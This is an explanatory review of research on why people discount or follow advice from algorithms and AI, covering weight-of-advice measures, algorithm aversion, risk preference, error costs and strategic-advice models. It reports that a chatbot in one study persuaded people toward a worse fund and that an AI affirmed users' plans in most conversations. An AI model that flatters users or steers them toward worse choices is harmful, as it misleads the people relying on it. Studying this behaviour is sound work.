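# Why decision makers discount advice from machines whose values they do not share

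## How do researchers measure whether people take a machine's advice?

Research on advice-taking examines how much people change a judgment or decision after hearing someone else's opinion. Psychologists developed the main methods by studying advice from humans, and researchers now apply them to advice from algorithms, which in this field include anything from a simple statistical formula to a large language model. People often give such advice less weight than its track record justifies. They may doubt its accuracy or think it serves a goal they do not share.

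Someone who sees only that a person rejected a machine's advice cannot tell whether she doubted its forecast or disliked the risk. Suppose an investment tool with a good forecasting record estimates a 60% chance that a fund gains 30% next year and a 40% chance that it loses 15%, for an expected gain of 12%. The tool recommends the fund over a savings account that pays 3%, and its user declines. She may doubt the forecast. If she puts the chance of the gain at only 30%, she expects the fund to lose 1.5%, so the savings account is the better choice. Or she may accept every number and dislike the risk. If she counts a lost dollar three times as heavily as a gained one, the fund's expected gain and loss cancel out, and the savings account is again the better choice.

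### The judge-advisor experiment

The standard method is the judge-advisor experiment. *Trust is a two-way street* (Haran and Weisel, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which a person (the judge) answers a question, often a numerical one, sees an advisor's answer to the same question, and may then revise their own. Many experimenters pay for accuracy, so ignoring good advice costs the judge money. The first answer shows what the judge would have said alone. Without it, a final answer close to the advice could mean either that the advice persuaded the judge or that the judge already agreed with it.

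From the three numbers researchers compute the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the person moves after seeing it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge first estimates 60, the machine's advice is 100, and the judge settles on 72. The judge has moved 12 of a possible 40, so the weight given to the advice is 0.3. Staying at 60 would give 0, moving to 80 would give 0.5, and adopting the advice would give 1.

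The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. Haran and Weisel lost about 1% of their observations this way. A judge can also move away from the advice or overshoot it. In the example, a final estimate of 50 gives −0.25 and one of 110 gives 1.25, which researchers by convention recode as 0 and 1. Recoding is mostly harmless, since few final estimates need it, but it matters for the mismatch explanation. A judge who suspects an advisor of pushing in a bad direction might well move the other way, and recoding gives that judge the same score as one who ignored the advice.

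*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats an old warning that a mean weight can suggest that everyone blends their own estimate with the machine's when some people do not. If three judges in ten adopt the advice completely and seven ignore it, the mean weight on the advice is 0.3, though nobody has a weight near 0.3.

Many decisions are choices between options rather than numerical estimates, such as whether a doctor operates or an investor buys a fund. For these, researchers use a switching rate, which is the share of cases in which the judge's final choice matches the advice, counting only cases in which the first choice differed from it. This measure is coarser because a judge whose confidence in the first choice falls from 90% to 55% has taken in much of the advice but still counts as unmoved.

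The influence of advice on a portfolio is harder still to measure, because a portfolio consists of many numbers that must add up to 100%. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the weight of advice to this case by measuring how far a person's revision moves along the straight line from the first portfolio to the recommended one. Suppose an investor holds 60%, 40% and 0% in three funds, the AI recommends 20%, 40% and 40%, and the investor ends at 50%, 20% and 30%. The weight is 0.5 because the investor moved half the recommended distance along that line, even though they also cut the middle fund, which the AI had not suggested changing.

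Choi and colleagues asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on the simulated result. Each participant then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated portfolio and could revise their own, which 81% did. The mean weight on the advice was 0.51 among those who revised and 0.41 overall. Because the researchers assigned the recommendations at random, they could also compare the two groups directly. The groups' final portfolios differed by about 37% as much as the recommendations did, so the advice affected how much risk people took. The task had no uniquely correct answer, though, so a weight of 0.41 is not evidence of a mistake. The remaining 0.59 may reflect both stubbornness and sound judgment about how much risk to bear in retirement.

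The bare measure gives no reason for a low weight, and the candidates go beyond accuracy and values. In the pension experiment 27% of participants believed that their own first portfolio beat the recommendation on both return and risk, while only 3% held one that did. Those who believed this wrongly closed about 14% of their distance to the advice, against 26% for the others. (Choi and colleagues asked about the belief after the decision, so some participants may have been justifying what they had already done.)

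People may also take less advice because evaluating it requires effort. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that advised either every time or only some of the time. Participants who considered themselves financially expert accepted less and less of the constant advice, although all of it was appropriate and nobody learned who had been right. The researchers attribute the decline to the accumulating work of checking each recommendation against one's own view. If they are right, a falling weight of advice over a long deployment does not necessarily mean that users doubt the system's accuracy or its aims.

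### How much weight people give to advice in general

For a long time researchers quoted a typical weight of about 0.3. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 results from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found a weight of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). The true figure may be somewhat lower, since the researchers' checks suggested that studies with low weights had gone unpublished. Judges moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the experimenters' description of the advisor suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. The findings on advisors' actual accuracy are weaker, because the researchers could code it for only 35% of the results.

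The usual benchmark is a weight of 0.5 on the advice, because this minimizes the variance of the judge's final error when judge and advisor are equally accurate and their errors are unbiased and independent. If each error has variance V, a judge who puts weight w on the advice ends up with an error variance of V × (w² + (1 − w)²). This is V when w = 0 and V/2 when w = 0.5. If the machine is more accurate than the judge, the best weight is above 0.5.

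The same formula gives a variance of about 0.52V for a weight of 0.39, which is hardly worse than the optimum. So mild discounting reduces accuracy only slightly if everyone does it on every question. But if the 0.39 comes from 39% of judges adopting the advice and 61% ignoring it, the variance stays at V because nobody averages the advice with their own estimate.

This pattern is called egocentric discounting, the habit of favouring one's own first estimate regardless of who gives the advice. Researchers have proposed several causes, which can operate together. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes two: people stay anchored to their first estimate, and they know their own reasons but cannot see the advisor's. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes it to confidence in one's first decision combined with little trust in the advice. The advisor's motives could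 also matter. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, draws on evolutionary models in which the best strategy depends partly on whether the advisor is really trying to help. People who have learned that some advisors mislead might discount advice a little by default.

People discount advice from machines too, even when they have no reason to suspect the machine. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) asked 89 people to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, then showed them the answer and stated confidence of one of seven artificial advisors. The task left no room for a conflict of values, since each answer was either right or wrong, and the researchers avoided describing the advisors as having intentions. In the first of two experiments, participants gave the advice a mean weight of 0.36. They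 thought the advisors were about as accurate as they were, estimating 55% for themselves and 56% for the advisors, when the true figures were 46% and 45%. The average weight stayed below 0.5 even for an advisor programmed to be 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant. In the second experiment, participants first read a description of the advisor's record and their own, and still gave the advice too little weight.

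A weight of 0.36 on a machine's advice is close to the weight people give advice in general, so a low weight alone is not evidence that people dislike machines or that their values clash with the machine's.

### Aversion, appreciation and reliance

To show that people treat machines differently, a study has to compare machines with human advisors. Algorithm aversion means giving less weight to an algorithm's advice than to equally good or worse advice from a human. Algorithm appreciation, a term from the paper of that name by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), means giving more weight to an algorithm's advice than to the same advice from a human. If the participants who gave the machine's advice a weight of 0.36 would have given the same advice from a person a weight of 0.30, they showed appreciation, even though they discounted the machine's advice.

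Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, collected two dozen published definitions of algorithm aversion, which vary in strictness. Some researchers apply the term to any general disapproval of algorithms, while others apply it only to people who abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Filiz and colleagues count a decision as aversion only when people know the algorithm is better and turn it down anyway.

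Their own experiment shows that such a definition depends on participants caring only about the payoff. Participants played a businessperson who had to assign a service, such as reading MRI scans or choosing recipes, either to an algorithm with a 70% chance of success or to human experts with a 60% chance. They earned €4 if the service succeeded, and the researchers counted every choice of the human experts as aversion. That is correct if participants care only about the €4, but some may choose the experts because they feel that a doctor should answer for a misread scan. The payment doesn't reflect that value, and the researchers would count the choice as aversion too.

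Reliance means acting on a machine's advice, and it can differ from the trust people say they have in the machine. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that the source people preferred did not predict whether or how they used its advice. The choice of method may even have produced contradictions between whole groups of studies. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, start from one such contradiction. In one kind of forecasting task, people favoured algorithms until they received feedback on the outcomes, and then favoured human judgment. In another kind, they favoured human judgment first and algorithms after feedback. The first group of studies had asked people which forecast they preferred, while the second had measured how far they moved towards it. Surveys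 in which people say they distrust AI are therefore weak evidence about how they will use its advice.

### Beliefs, preferences and value mismatch

The investment tool gives a forecast and a recommendation. The forecast, a 60% chance of a gain, expresses a belief, meaning an estimate of how likely an outcome is. The recommendation to buy also depends on preferences about which outcomes are good and which errors are worse than others, so two advisors with the same forecast can make opposite recommendations.

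Risk preference matters especially here. It is how much expected gain a person or system will give up to avoid or seek uncertainty. The tool recommends the option with the highest expected gain, but the user who believes the forecast and still chooses the savings account gives up nine percentage points of expected gain for safety. This difference between what the advisor's recommendations aim at and what the decision maker wants is called a value mismatch.

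The mismatch a decision maker perceives between her values and a machine's can differ from the actual one. A bank customer might reject a tool's advice because she thinks the tool is reckless, even though the bank set it to her own stated tolerance for risk. Another customer may follow a tool that takes far more risk than he would accept, because it never occurs to him that software has a setting for risk. A study of the mismatch explanation has to measure both kinds of mismatch, because only the perceived one can influence how much weight a person gives to advice, while the actual one determines whether following it serves that person well.

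Most judge-advisor experiments were not designed to study advice from someone with different values. They ask for estimates of facts, where judge and advisor both want the right number. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* points out that in the vast majority of them, the "advice" is not something a person offered in order to help. Bailey and colleagues could not analyse advisors' trustworthiness or their similarity to the judge, because few studies had measured either. The pooled figure of 0.39 therefore mostly reflects how people combine beliefs.

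In a more informative design, researchers ask the judge for a probability as well as a decision. If the investor raises her estimate of the chance of a gain from 30% to 60% after seeing the forecast but still declines to invest, doubt about the forecast cannot be the reason, and her attitude to risk is a more likely one. If her estimate stays at 30%, she doubts the forecast. This design does not completely separate the two explanations, because an investor may disbelieve the 60% forecast if she thinks the tool's maker earns a commission on risky funds. Researchers would then record her worry about the tool's purpose as doubt about its accuracy.

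## How often do people discount machine advice, and how much does accuracy explain?

On the accuracy explanation, people weigh a machine's advice by how accurate they believe the machine to be, and its aims play no part. The benchmark weight of 0.5 assumes that judge and advisor are equally accurate. If the judge's errors instead have variance J and the advisor's have variance A, and the errors are still unbiased and independent, the best weight on the advice is

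best weight = J / (J + A)

The average weight of 0.39 is therefore right for a judge who believes that the advisor's typical error is about 25% larger than her own, so a little overconfidence is enough to produce the usual discount.

The explanation also predicts that people will give advice less weight if they have seen the advisor make mistakes or if they rate their own skill highly. Two older papers that researchers often cite against each other support these predictions.

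### Errors and expertise

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) popularized the term algorithm aversion. Their participants chose between an algorithm's estimate and a human one, either their own or another participant's. Those who had seen the algorithm err became less likely to choose it, although they tolerated human mistakes. This made their choices less accurate, because the algorithm was better on average. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the control conditions chose the algorithm more often than the human, and that later researchers have still cited the paper as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms.

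The timing fits the accuracy explanation, since people were willing to use the algorithm until they saw evidence of its errors. The strength of their reaction fits less well. Someone who expects a machine to be nearly perfect should think less of it after a mistake, but should not rank it below a person who makes more mistakes. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, notes that people often abandon an algorithm even when its mistakes are similar to a human's or fewer. They may be misjudging its accuracy from a few memorable failures, or they may mind an error more when a machine makes it.

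Logg and colleagues gave their participants no such evidence of error and found algorithm appreciation. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again, and accurate final guesses earned entry to a raffle for $10. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. It was the average of 415 earlier guesses, so the researchers could truthfully describe it as either the output of an algorithm or the average guess of past participants. The weight on advice was 0.45 when participants were told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they were told it came from past participants.

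By the formula above, a weight of 0.45 is right for someone who thinks the algorithm's typical error is 11% larger than her own, and 0.30 is right for someone who thinks other people's typical error is 53% larger than her own. Both groups underrated advice that was almost perfect, but the group that thought an algorithm had produced it underrated it less. People who were better with numbers gave more weight to the algorithm's advice, but not to the human advice. Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation again when people forecast the chart positions of songs and guessed how attractive one person would find another. When they asked other researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, those researchers expected aversion.

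The effect weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among national security professionals who make forecasts regularly. These professionals took less of the algorithm's advice than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. The accuracy explanation predicts this for people who are too sure of their own judgment, whatever they think of algorithms.

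### Separating doubt from dislike

To test the accuracy explanation against a rival, a researcher needs a situation in which the two predict different behaviour. Antoniou finds one by adapting a model that economists developed to study gender discrimination. In the model, an evaluator reads an answer, knows whether a human or an algorithm gave it, and decides whether to endorse it. She has a prior belief about how good each source's answers are on average, and reading the answer gives her further evidence about its quality. She may also dislike endorsing one of the sources, however good its answers are. If p is the precision of her prior belief (the inverse of its variance) and s is the precision of what she learns from reading, the advantage of a human answer over an algorithm's answer that looks equally good is

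advantage = p / (p + s) × (believed difference in ability) + (difference in dislike)

Suppose a decision maker believes that human answers are on average 2 points better and dislikes endorsing an algorithm by 0.5 points. If reading the answer is as informative as her prior belief, the human answer has an advantage of 1.5 points. The advantage falls to 0.7 if reading is nine times as informative, and to 0.5 if she can verify the answer completely. Her doubt about the algorithm's ability matters less as answers become easier to check, but her dislike stays the same, so the part of her aversion that disappears on easily checked questions comes from doubt and the rest from dislike.

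In March 2025 Antoniou asked 349 people in the UK to judge whether each of five answers to economics questions was correct, and paid them £0.50 for every correct judgment. Some participants got questions with clear mathematical answers, and others got policy questions that called for more judgment. Participants learned that economists had given the answers, or that AI chatbots had, or they learned nothing about the source. The answers were the same in all three conditions.

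Antoniou scored each participant by subtracting the number of answers they called incorrect from the number they called correct. The source of the answers made no significant difference to this score on the mathematical questions (p = 0.746) or the policy questions (p = 0.418). Because the experiment found no aversion, it could not show where aversion comes from.

The result is also consistent with a moderate effect. For the mathematical questions, Antoniou treated the sources as equivalent if their scores differed by less than 1.5. Calling one answer correct instead of incorrect raises the score by 2, so this margin allows a difference of up to 15 percentage points in the share of answers that people called correct. For the policy questions, Antoniou did not test for equivalence and only found no significant difference between groups of 67 and 68 people.

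The task also gave participants little reason to act on a difference in values. Even the policy questions had an official answer, which at least 70% of academic economists agreed on, and participants earned money by matching it. The model has no separate term for suspicion about an advisor's aims, so such suspicion would appear as doubt about the advisor's ability.

### Preferring human advice and using it

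People often say they prefer advice from a human. The University of Auckland's *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* (2024) describes a study in which 3,600 Americans imagined receiving stock-market advice from human experts, AI or both, and preferred the human advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarizes a meta-analysis that reports a strong "human superiority effect". It is less clear whether such preferences affect decisions when money is at stake.

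Musso and Kappes, of City St George's, University of London, ran three experiments on financial advice from humans and AI, with more than 1,250 people. *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes the procedure. Participants first said whether they would rather have advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. They then studied investments on which they could win or lose real money and made a provisional decision. The researchers randomly assigned them a recommendation from either a human or an AI, after which they could change the amount they invested. In all three experiments, people used the AI's advice about as much as the human's.

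One of the experiments also measured trust. People who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human advisor, but the AI's recommendation influenced them no less than it did others. Musso and Kappes suggest that people can dislike the technology for reasons that hardly affect how they judge a particular piece of advice, and that they use a recommendation if it looks useful and convincing.

Musso and Kappes did not examine whether the recommendations were accurate or profitable, so their finding of equal use does not show that participants used the advice well. Random assignment also removed the choice of advisor, where a preference for humans would matter most. Outside the laboratory, a saver who prefers a human advisor can hire one and never see what the AI would have recommended. A judge-advisor experiment cannot detect this rejection because every participant receives the advice.

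Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared people's preferences before and after they had seen the advice. They took twenty moral dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and had GPT-4 answer them, with one of Appiah's answers as a style guide. In a pilot study with 187 people, including business students and a panel of scholars and clergy, participants who did not know the source rated the AI's answers and Appiah's about equally useful. When they had to pick one, they picked the AI's 57% of the time.

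The main experiment randomly assigned 658 people to three groups, and the analysis covers 642 of them. Among those who saw only the dilemmas, 72.6% preferred advice from a human expert to advice from an AI. Among those who read both answers with their sources labelled, 53.2% preferred the human's. Among those who read the answers without labels, 46.3% did.

The label therefore reduced the share of people choosing the AI's advice by about 7 percentage points once they could read it. The drop from 72.6% to 53.2% is almost three times as large, which suggests that much of the initial reluctance came from low expectations of the AI's advice. But some of the drop may come from the wording of the questions, because the first group said whose advice they would prefer to receive, while the other two said which answer was more useful to the reader. A person can find GPT-4's answer more useful and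 still prefer to receive advice from a human.

This experiment supports the accuracy explanation only if a useful answer to a moral dilemma is like an accurate forecast. The two are partly alike, since an advisor on a moral dilemma can overlook a relevant fact or argue badly. But readers may also find an answer useful because they share the values behind it. Those who expected poor advice from an AI may have expected weak reasoning or values unlike their own, and a sensible answer would have reassured them about both.

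In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people rated AI advice more highly than human advice but didn't act on it more. Some of the 572 participants served as advisors. The others decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won, either after a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or without advice. They rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

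The AI seldom gave people anything to resist, so it would be wrong to conclude that they ignored it. It affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors, and both kinds of advisor rarely challenged participants. When advisors suggested a donation, the average was £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for the humans. If an advisor endorses a person's plan, we can infer little from her donation about how much weight she would give to advice she disagreed with. When the researchers asked the same model outside a conversation to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials.

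Other experiments on moral behaviour have had mixed results. Maier and colleagues cite a study by Babin and Chauhan (2026) in which people playing economic games preferred human advice and behaved more generously after it than after AI advice. They also cite a study by Leib and colleagues (2024) in which advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from a human or an AI. People who prefer human advice therefore sometimes act on it more, but ratings of advice do not consistently predict how much people rely on it.

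### When acceptance depends on what the AI recommends

People may accept one kind of recommendation from a machine and reject another, and an average weight can hide this. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* reports this pattern among experts who evaluate financial technology investments, based on two randomized experiments, a field study and an interview study. The AI's advice significantly influenced the experts' evaluations when it advised against an investment, but had no significant effect when it advised investing.

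The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the experts' beliefs about which kinds of knowledge the AI could use. Evaluating an investment takes explicit knowledge, which people can write down as criteria, such as a company's revenue, and tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words, such as a sense of whether a founder will cope with setbacks. The experts believed that AI could use explicit knowledge well but were less confident that it could use tacit knowledge. An investment that fails the explicit criteria is a bad one whatever its other qualities, so the AI could correctly reject it on those criteria alone. To recommend an investment correctly, it would have to judge the tacit criteria too.

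An expert with these beliefs should treat the two recommendations differently. Suppose half of all proposals pass the explicit criteria, half of those also pass the tacit ones, and only proposals that pass both are worth funding. If an AI judges the explicit criteria perfectly but cannot judge the tacit ones, its advice against investing is always right and its advice to invest is right half the time. It therefore makes sense to accept the rejections and look more closely at the other proposals, which is roughly what the experts did. Advice to invest led them to examine the tacit criteria, and they often ended up disagreeing with the AI.

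The accuracy explanation is most persuasive here, because a single overall level of trust in AI could not produce this pattern. But it does not fully explain the result. In the example, advice to invest still raises the chance that a proposal is good from 25% to 50%, so it should have some effect on an expert unless she has already checked the explicit criteria and found the same thing.

The researchers also considered loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain. Experts who fear losses might welcome any reason not to invest. The researchers rejected this explanation because loss aversion should have affected how the experts treated both kinds of advice, and they did not treat human advice in the same asymmetric way.

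A value mismatch could also explain that comparison. An expert who thinks the AI accepts risks she would refuse has reason to discount its advice to invest. She would take its rejections seriously, because even an advisor more willing to take risks saw a problem. She would have no reason to treat a human colleague's advice this way if his caution matched her own. The experts' beliefs about AI and tacit knowledge favour the researchers' account, but the pattern of acceptance fits both explanations. To distinguish them, a study would have to vary how much risk the AI accepts while keeping its knowledge the same.

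Whatever the cause of the asymmetry, experts who act on an AI's rejections and ignore its approvals will make fewer investments than they would have made alone, because the advice can only lead them to drop investments. This happens even if the AI's approvals are as reliable as its rejections.

### What beliefs about accuracy leave unexplained

Beliefs about accuracy can lead people to discount an AI that disagrees with them, even when they are not defending their values or pride. Suppose a judge believes that on a yes-or-no question she is right 80% of the time and the AI 70% of the time, with independent errors. If the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the judge is 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%. She should keep her answer but be less sure of it. The disagreement alone lowers her estimate of the AI's chance of being right on this question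 from 70% to 37%.

Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, reports that participants in a 440-person experiment also became less confident when advice labelled as coming from AI contradicted them. The decline was larger among those who rejected the advice, an influence that the rate of switching answers would not measure.

Accuracy explains less when people follow advice that they could see is bad. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), 3,700 participants (University of Bayreuth, 2026) chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advisors with a financial incentive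 to persuade also moved people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less.

These participants gave the AI too much weight when its advice was bad, possibly because they overestimated its competence. The result is harder to reconcile with the mismatch explanation, because in this task the chatbot had just as much influence when the researchers told participants that it belonged to a bank that stood to gain from their choice.

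Other decisions have no correct answer, so an advisor cannot be more accurate about them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied 50 specialists in causal inference who analysed data with an AI coding agent. At four points in the analysis, the specialists chose between two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent argued for. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They may have assumed that the agent knew better, or they may have had no strong view of their own. Either way, people do not automatically fall back on their own judgment when a question has no right answer.

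Accuracy most clearly fails to explain people's choices when they value an advisor for reasons other than expertise. Dolan (2026), in *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner*, reports that people in one study were far more willing to accept financial advice from a romantic partner than from an AI, though few people's partners are financial experts. A partner's advice could be more suitable because the partner knows a good deal about the person's circumstances and plans, but the findings suggest that emotional connection and the feeling that the partner cares about the person's well-being matter most. A better forecasting record would not give an AI the advantage that comes from this trust in the partner's motives.

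## When is it reasonable to reject advice from an accurate machine?

A person can reasonably reject a machine's recommendation even if she fully believes its forecast, because she may weigh the possible outcomes differently.

### Risk preference

A person can choose between $40 for certain and a 50% chance of $100. The gamble pays $50 on average, so a risk-neutral advisor, which compares only average payoffs, recommends it.

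The person who receives this advice agrees that the chance is 50%. But each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before, and the square root of a sum describes how much she values it. Economists call this measure of value utility. In the standard theory, people choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

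utility of $40 for certain = √40 ≈ 6.32

expected utility of the gamble = 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5

She should take the $40. A better forecast would not change this, because she already accepts the odds. She would take the gamble only if the chance of winning were above 63%, while the advisor recommends it whenever the chance is above 40%, so they disagree whenever the chance is between those two figures.

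People this cautious are common. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reviews evidence on risk preference, including an experiment in which Holt and Laury (2002) had people choose repeatedly between a safer and a riskier lottery. Depending on the condition, 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse, 13% to 29% were risk-neutral and 6% to 15% sought risk. Holt and Laury put typical risk aversion at 0.3 to 0.5, on a scale where 0 is risk neutrality and 0.5 is square-root utility. Anyone above about 0.24 should refuse the gamble in the example.

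Philosophers disagree about a harder case that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe. Two people would each enjoy dinner at a new restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one, and they agree that the chance of getting a table at the new one is 50%. The new restaurant has the higher expected utility for both, but one person books the mediocre restaurant to be safe. Diminishing value cannot explain her choice, because the utilities already include it. Strict defenders of expected utility would call the choice a mistake. Others think people may reasonably give extra weight to the worst outcome. On their view, she could reasonably reject a machine's advice even if the machine had the correct odds and an exact measure of how much she would enjoy each dinner.

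Even people who accept this second view can think that some risk preferences are unreasonable. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a driver who likes to go 30 miles per hour over the speed limit, and argue that a self-driving car should not copy him.

Caution is also harder to defend as a habit than in a single decision. If the person in the first example faces the same choice 100 times and adds up the results, the safe option pays $4,000 and the gambles pay $5,000 on average. The gambles have less than a 2% chance of paying under $4,000 in total, so even with square-root utility she should now follow the advisor. Clatterbuck and colleagues make a similar point about retirement savings, where someone who picks the safe option for every investment will almost certainly end up with much less money.

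### Error costs

Many machines advise people whether to act on a possible danger, such as a tumour or a fraudulent payment. Acting when there is no danger is a false alarm, or false positive, and failing to act on a real danger is a miss, or false negative. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the chance of danger is p, then

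expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × C_FP

expected cost of not acting = p × C_FN

Acting is better when its expected cost is lower. Setting the two costs equal and solving for p gives the decision threshold, the probability above which it is better to act:

p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

A machine designed to treat a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm recommends action when the chance of danger is above 20%. A person who thinks the two errors are equally bad should act only when it is above 50%. Between 20% and 50%, her best choice differs from the machine's advice, even if she accepts its estimate of the danger. At 30%, for instance, acting has a 70% chance of being a false alarm and waiting has a 30% chance of being a miss, so she should wait.

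Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version of the formula and applies the idea to credit cards. In his example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent purchase, because this may prevent further fraud, and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because this annoys the customer. If the bank approves a purchase, it earns 2% of the price if the purchase is legitimate and loses the whole price if it is fraudulent. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 purchase once the chance of fraud exceeds about 4%. Just above that threshold, about 96% of the purchases it refuses are legitimate. A customer could easily conclude that the bank's software is bad at detecting fraud, when it may be estimating the chance correctly and the bank minds losing $1,000 more than annoying her.

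Signal detection theory, which grew out of experiments on whether people could detect very faint lights, separates these two possibilities. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell danger from safety. The criterion is how much evidence they require before they say that danger is present. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate, which is the share of real dangers that a person or machine detects, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of safe cases that it calls dangerous:

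sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A negative criterion means a tendency to report danger.

Suppose the advisor and the person from the threshold example both have a sensitivity of 2, and half of all cases are dangerous. The advisor, whose threshold is 20%, detects 95% of the dangers and raises a false alarm in 38% of the safe cases. The person, whose threshold is 50%, detects 84% and raises a false alarm in 16%. They are equally good at telling danger from safety, but the advisor is right 79% of the time and the person 84%. Someone who compared only these last two percentages would mistake a difference in values for a difference in skill.

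Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, use the theory to explain trust in people who manage hazards. They propose that the public judges these managers on their ability to tell danger from safety, their tendency to assume danger when unsure, and their openness. In one experiment, participants read about eight events at a nuclear power station and rated how each would change their trust in its managers. The events varied in whether there was a danger, whether the managers judged this correctly, and whether they told the public.

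Correct judgments did not produce significantly better changes in trust than incorrect ones, mainly because of the false alarms. When managers shut down the plant and warned residents because a faulty warning system had gone off, participants trusted them more, and the increase was larger than when the managers detected and disclosed a real danger. Participants apparently treated the error as evidence that the managers put safety first.

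These were ratings of trust after single, imagined events, and Eiser and White expect people to lose patience with repeated false alarms. They also doubt that a false alarm would increase trust in a police officer who shoots a suspected suicide bomber. In later work, *The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers*, White and Johnson (2010) nonetheless found support for all three criteria of the general model across three experiments and four surveys. Johnson and White (2010), in *The Importance of Multiple Performance Criteria for Understanding Trust in Risk Managers*, argue that it can be reasonable to trust one aspect of a manager's performance and not another. Similarly, a person can trust a machine's sensitivity but reject its criterion.

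### Strategic advice

So far we have assumed that the advisor reports its forecast honestly. An advisor that serves someone else's interests may slant its forecast, and then the user has to decide how much of it to believe. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the classic model of this problem.

Suppose a machine advisor has correctly calculated what share of a client's savings should go into stocks, but is set to favor a share 5 percentage points higher because its owner earns fees on stocks. The client knows about this bias but doesn't know the right share, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The advisor can tell her anything without penalty, and she cannot check it, a situation economists call cheap talk. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the share the client chooses and the share that side prefers.

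The client cannot simply trust an exact figure, because the advisor would then add 5 points to the truth. If she expected this and subtracted 5 points, the advisor would add 10. Crawford and Sobel prove that in any equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, the advisor reveals only which of several ranges contains the right share.

The client responds to each message by choosing the midpoint of the range. When the right share lies exactly on the boundary between two ranges, the advisor must have nothing to gain from sending one message instead of the other, so the share it prefers must be halfway between the two midpoints. This is possible only if each range is longer than the one below it by four times the bias. If b is the bias as a fraction of the whole scale, N ranges fit on the scale only if

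2 × b × N × (N − 1) < 1

With a bias of 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the advisor can send at most three credible messages. These amount to "low" for a right share below 13%, "medium" for 13% to 47% and "high" for anything above that. The client responds by putting about 7%, 30% or 73% of her savings into stocks. According to *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025), the maximum falls to two messages at a bias of 1/12 and to one at a bias of 1/4, where the advisor sends the same message in every case and the client learns nothing.

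Without advice, a client should choose 50%, which gives an average squared error of 0.083. The advisor's three messages reduce that error to 0.016, about 81% less. She should therefore treat advice from an advisor with a small conflict of interest as a rough guide rather than reject it. If the advisor's bias is 0.25 or more, she should ignore the advice however much the advisor knows.

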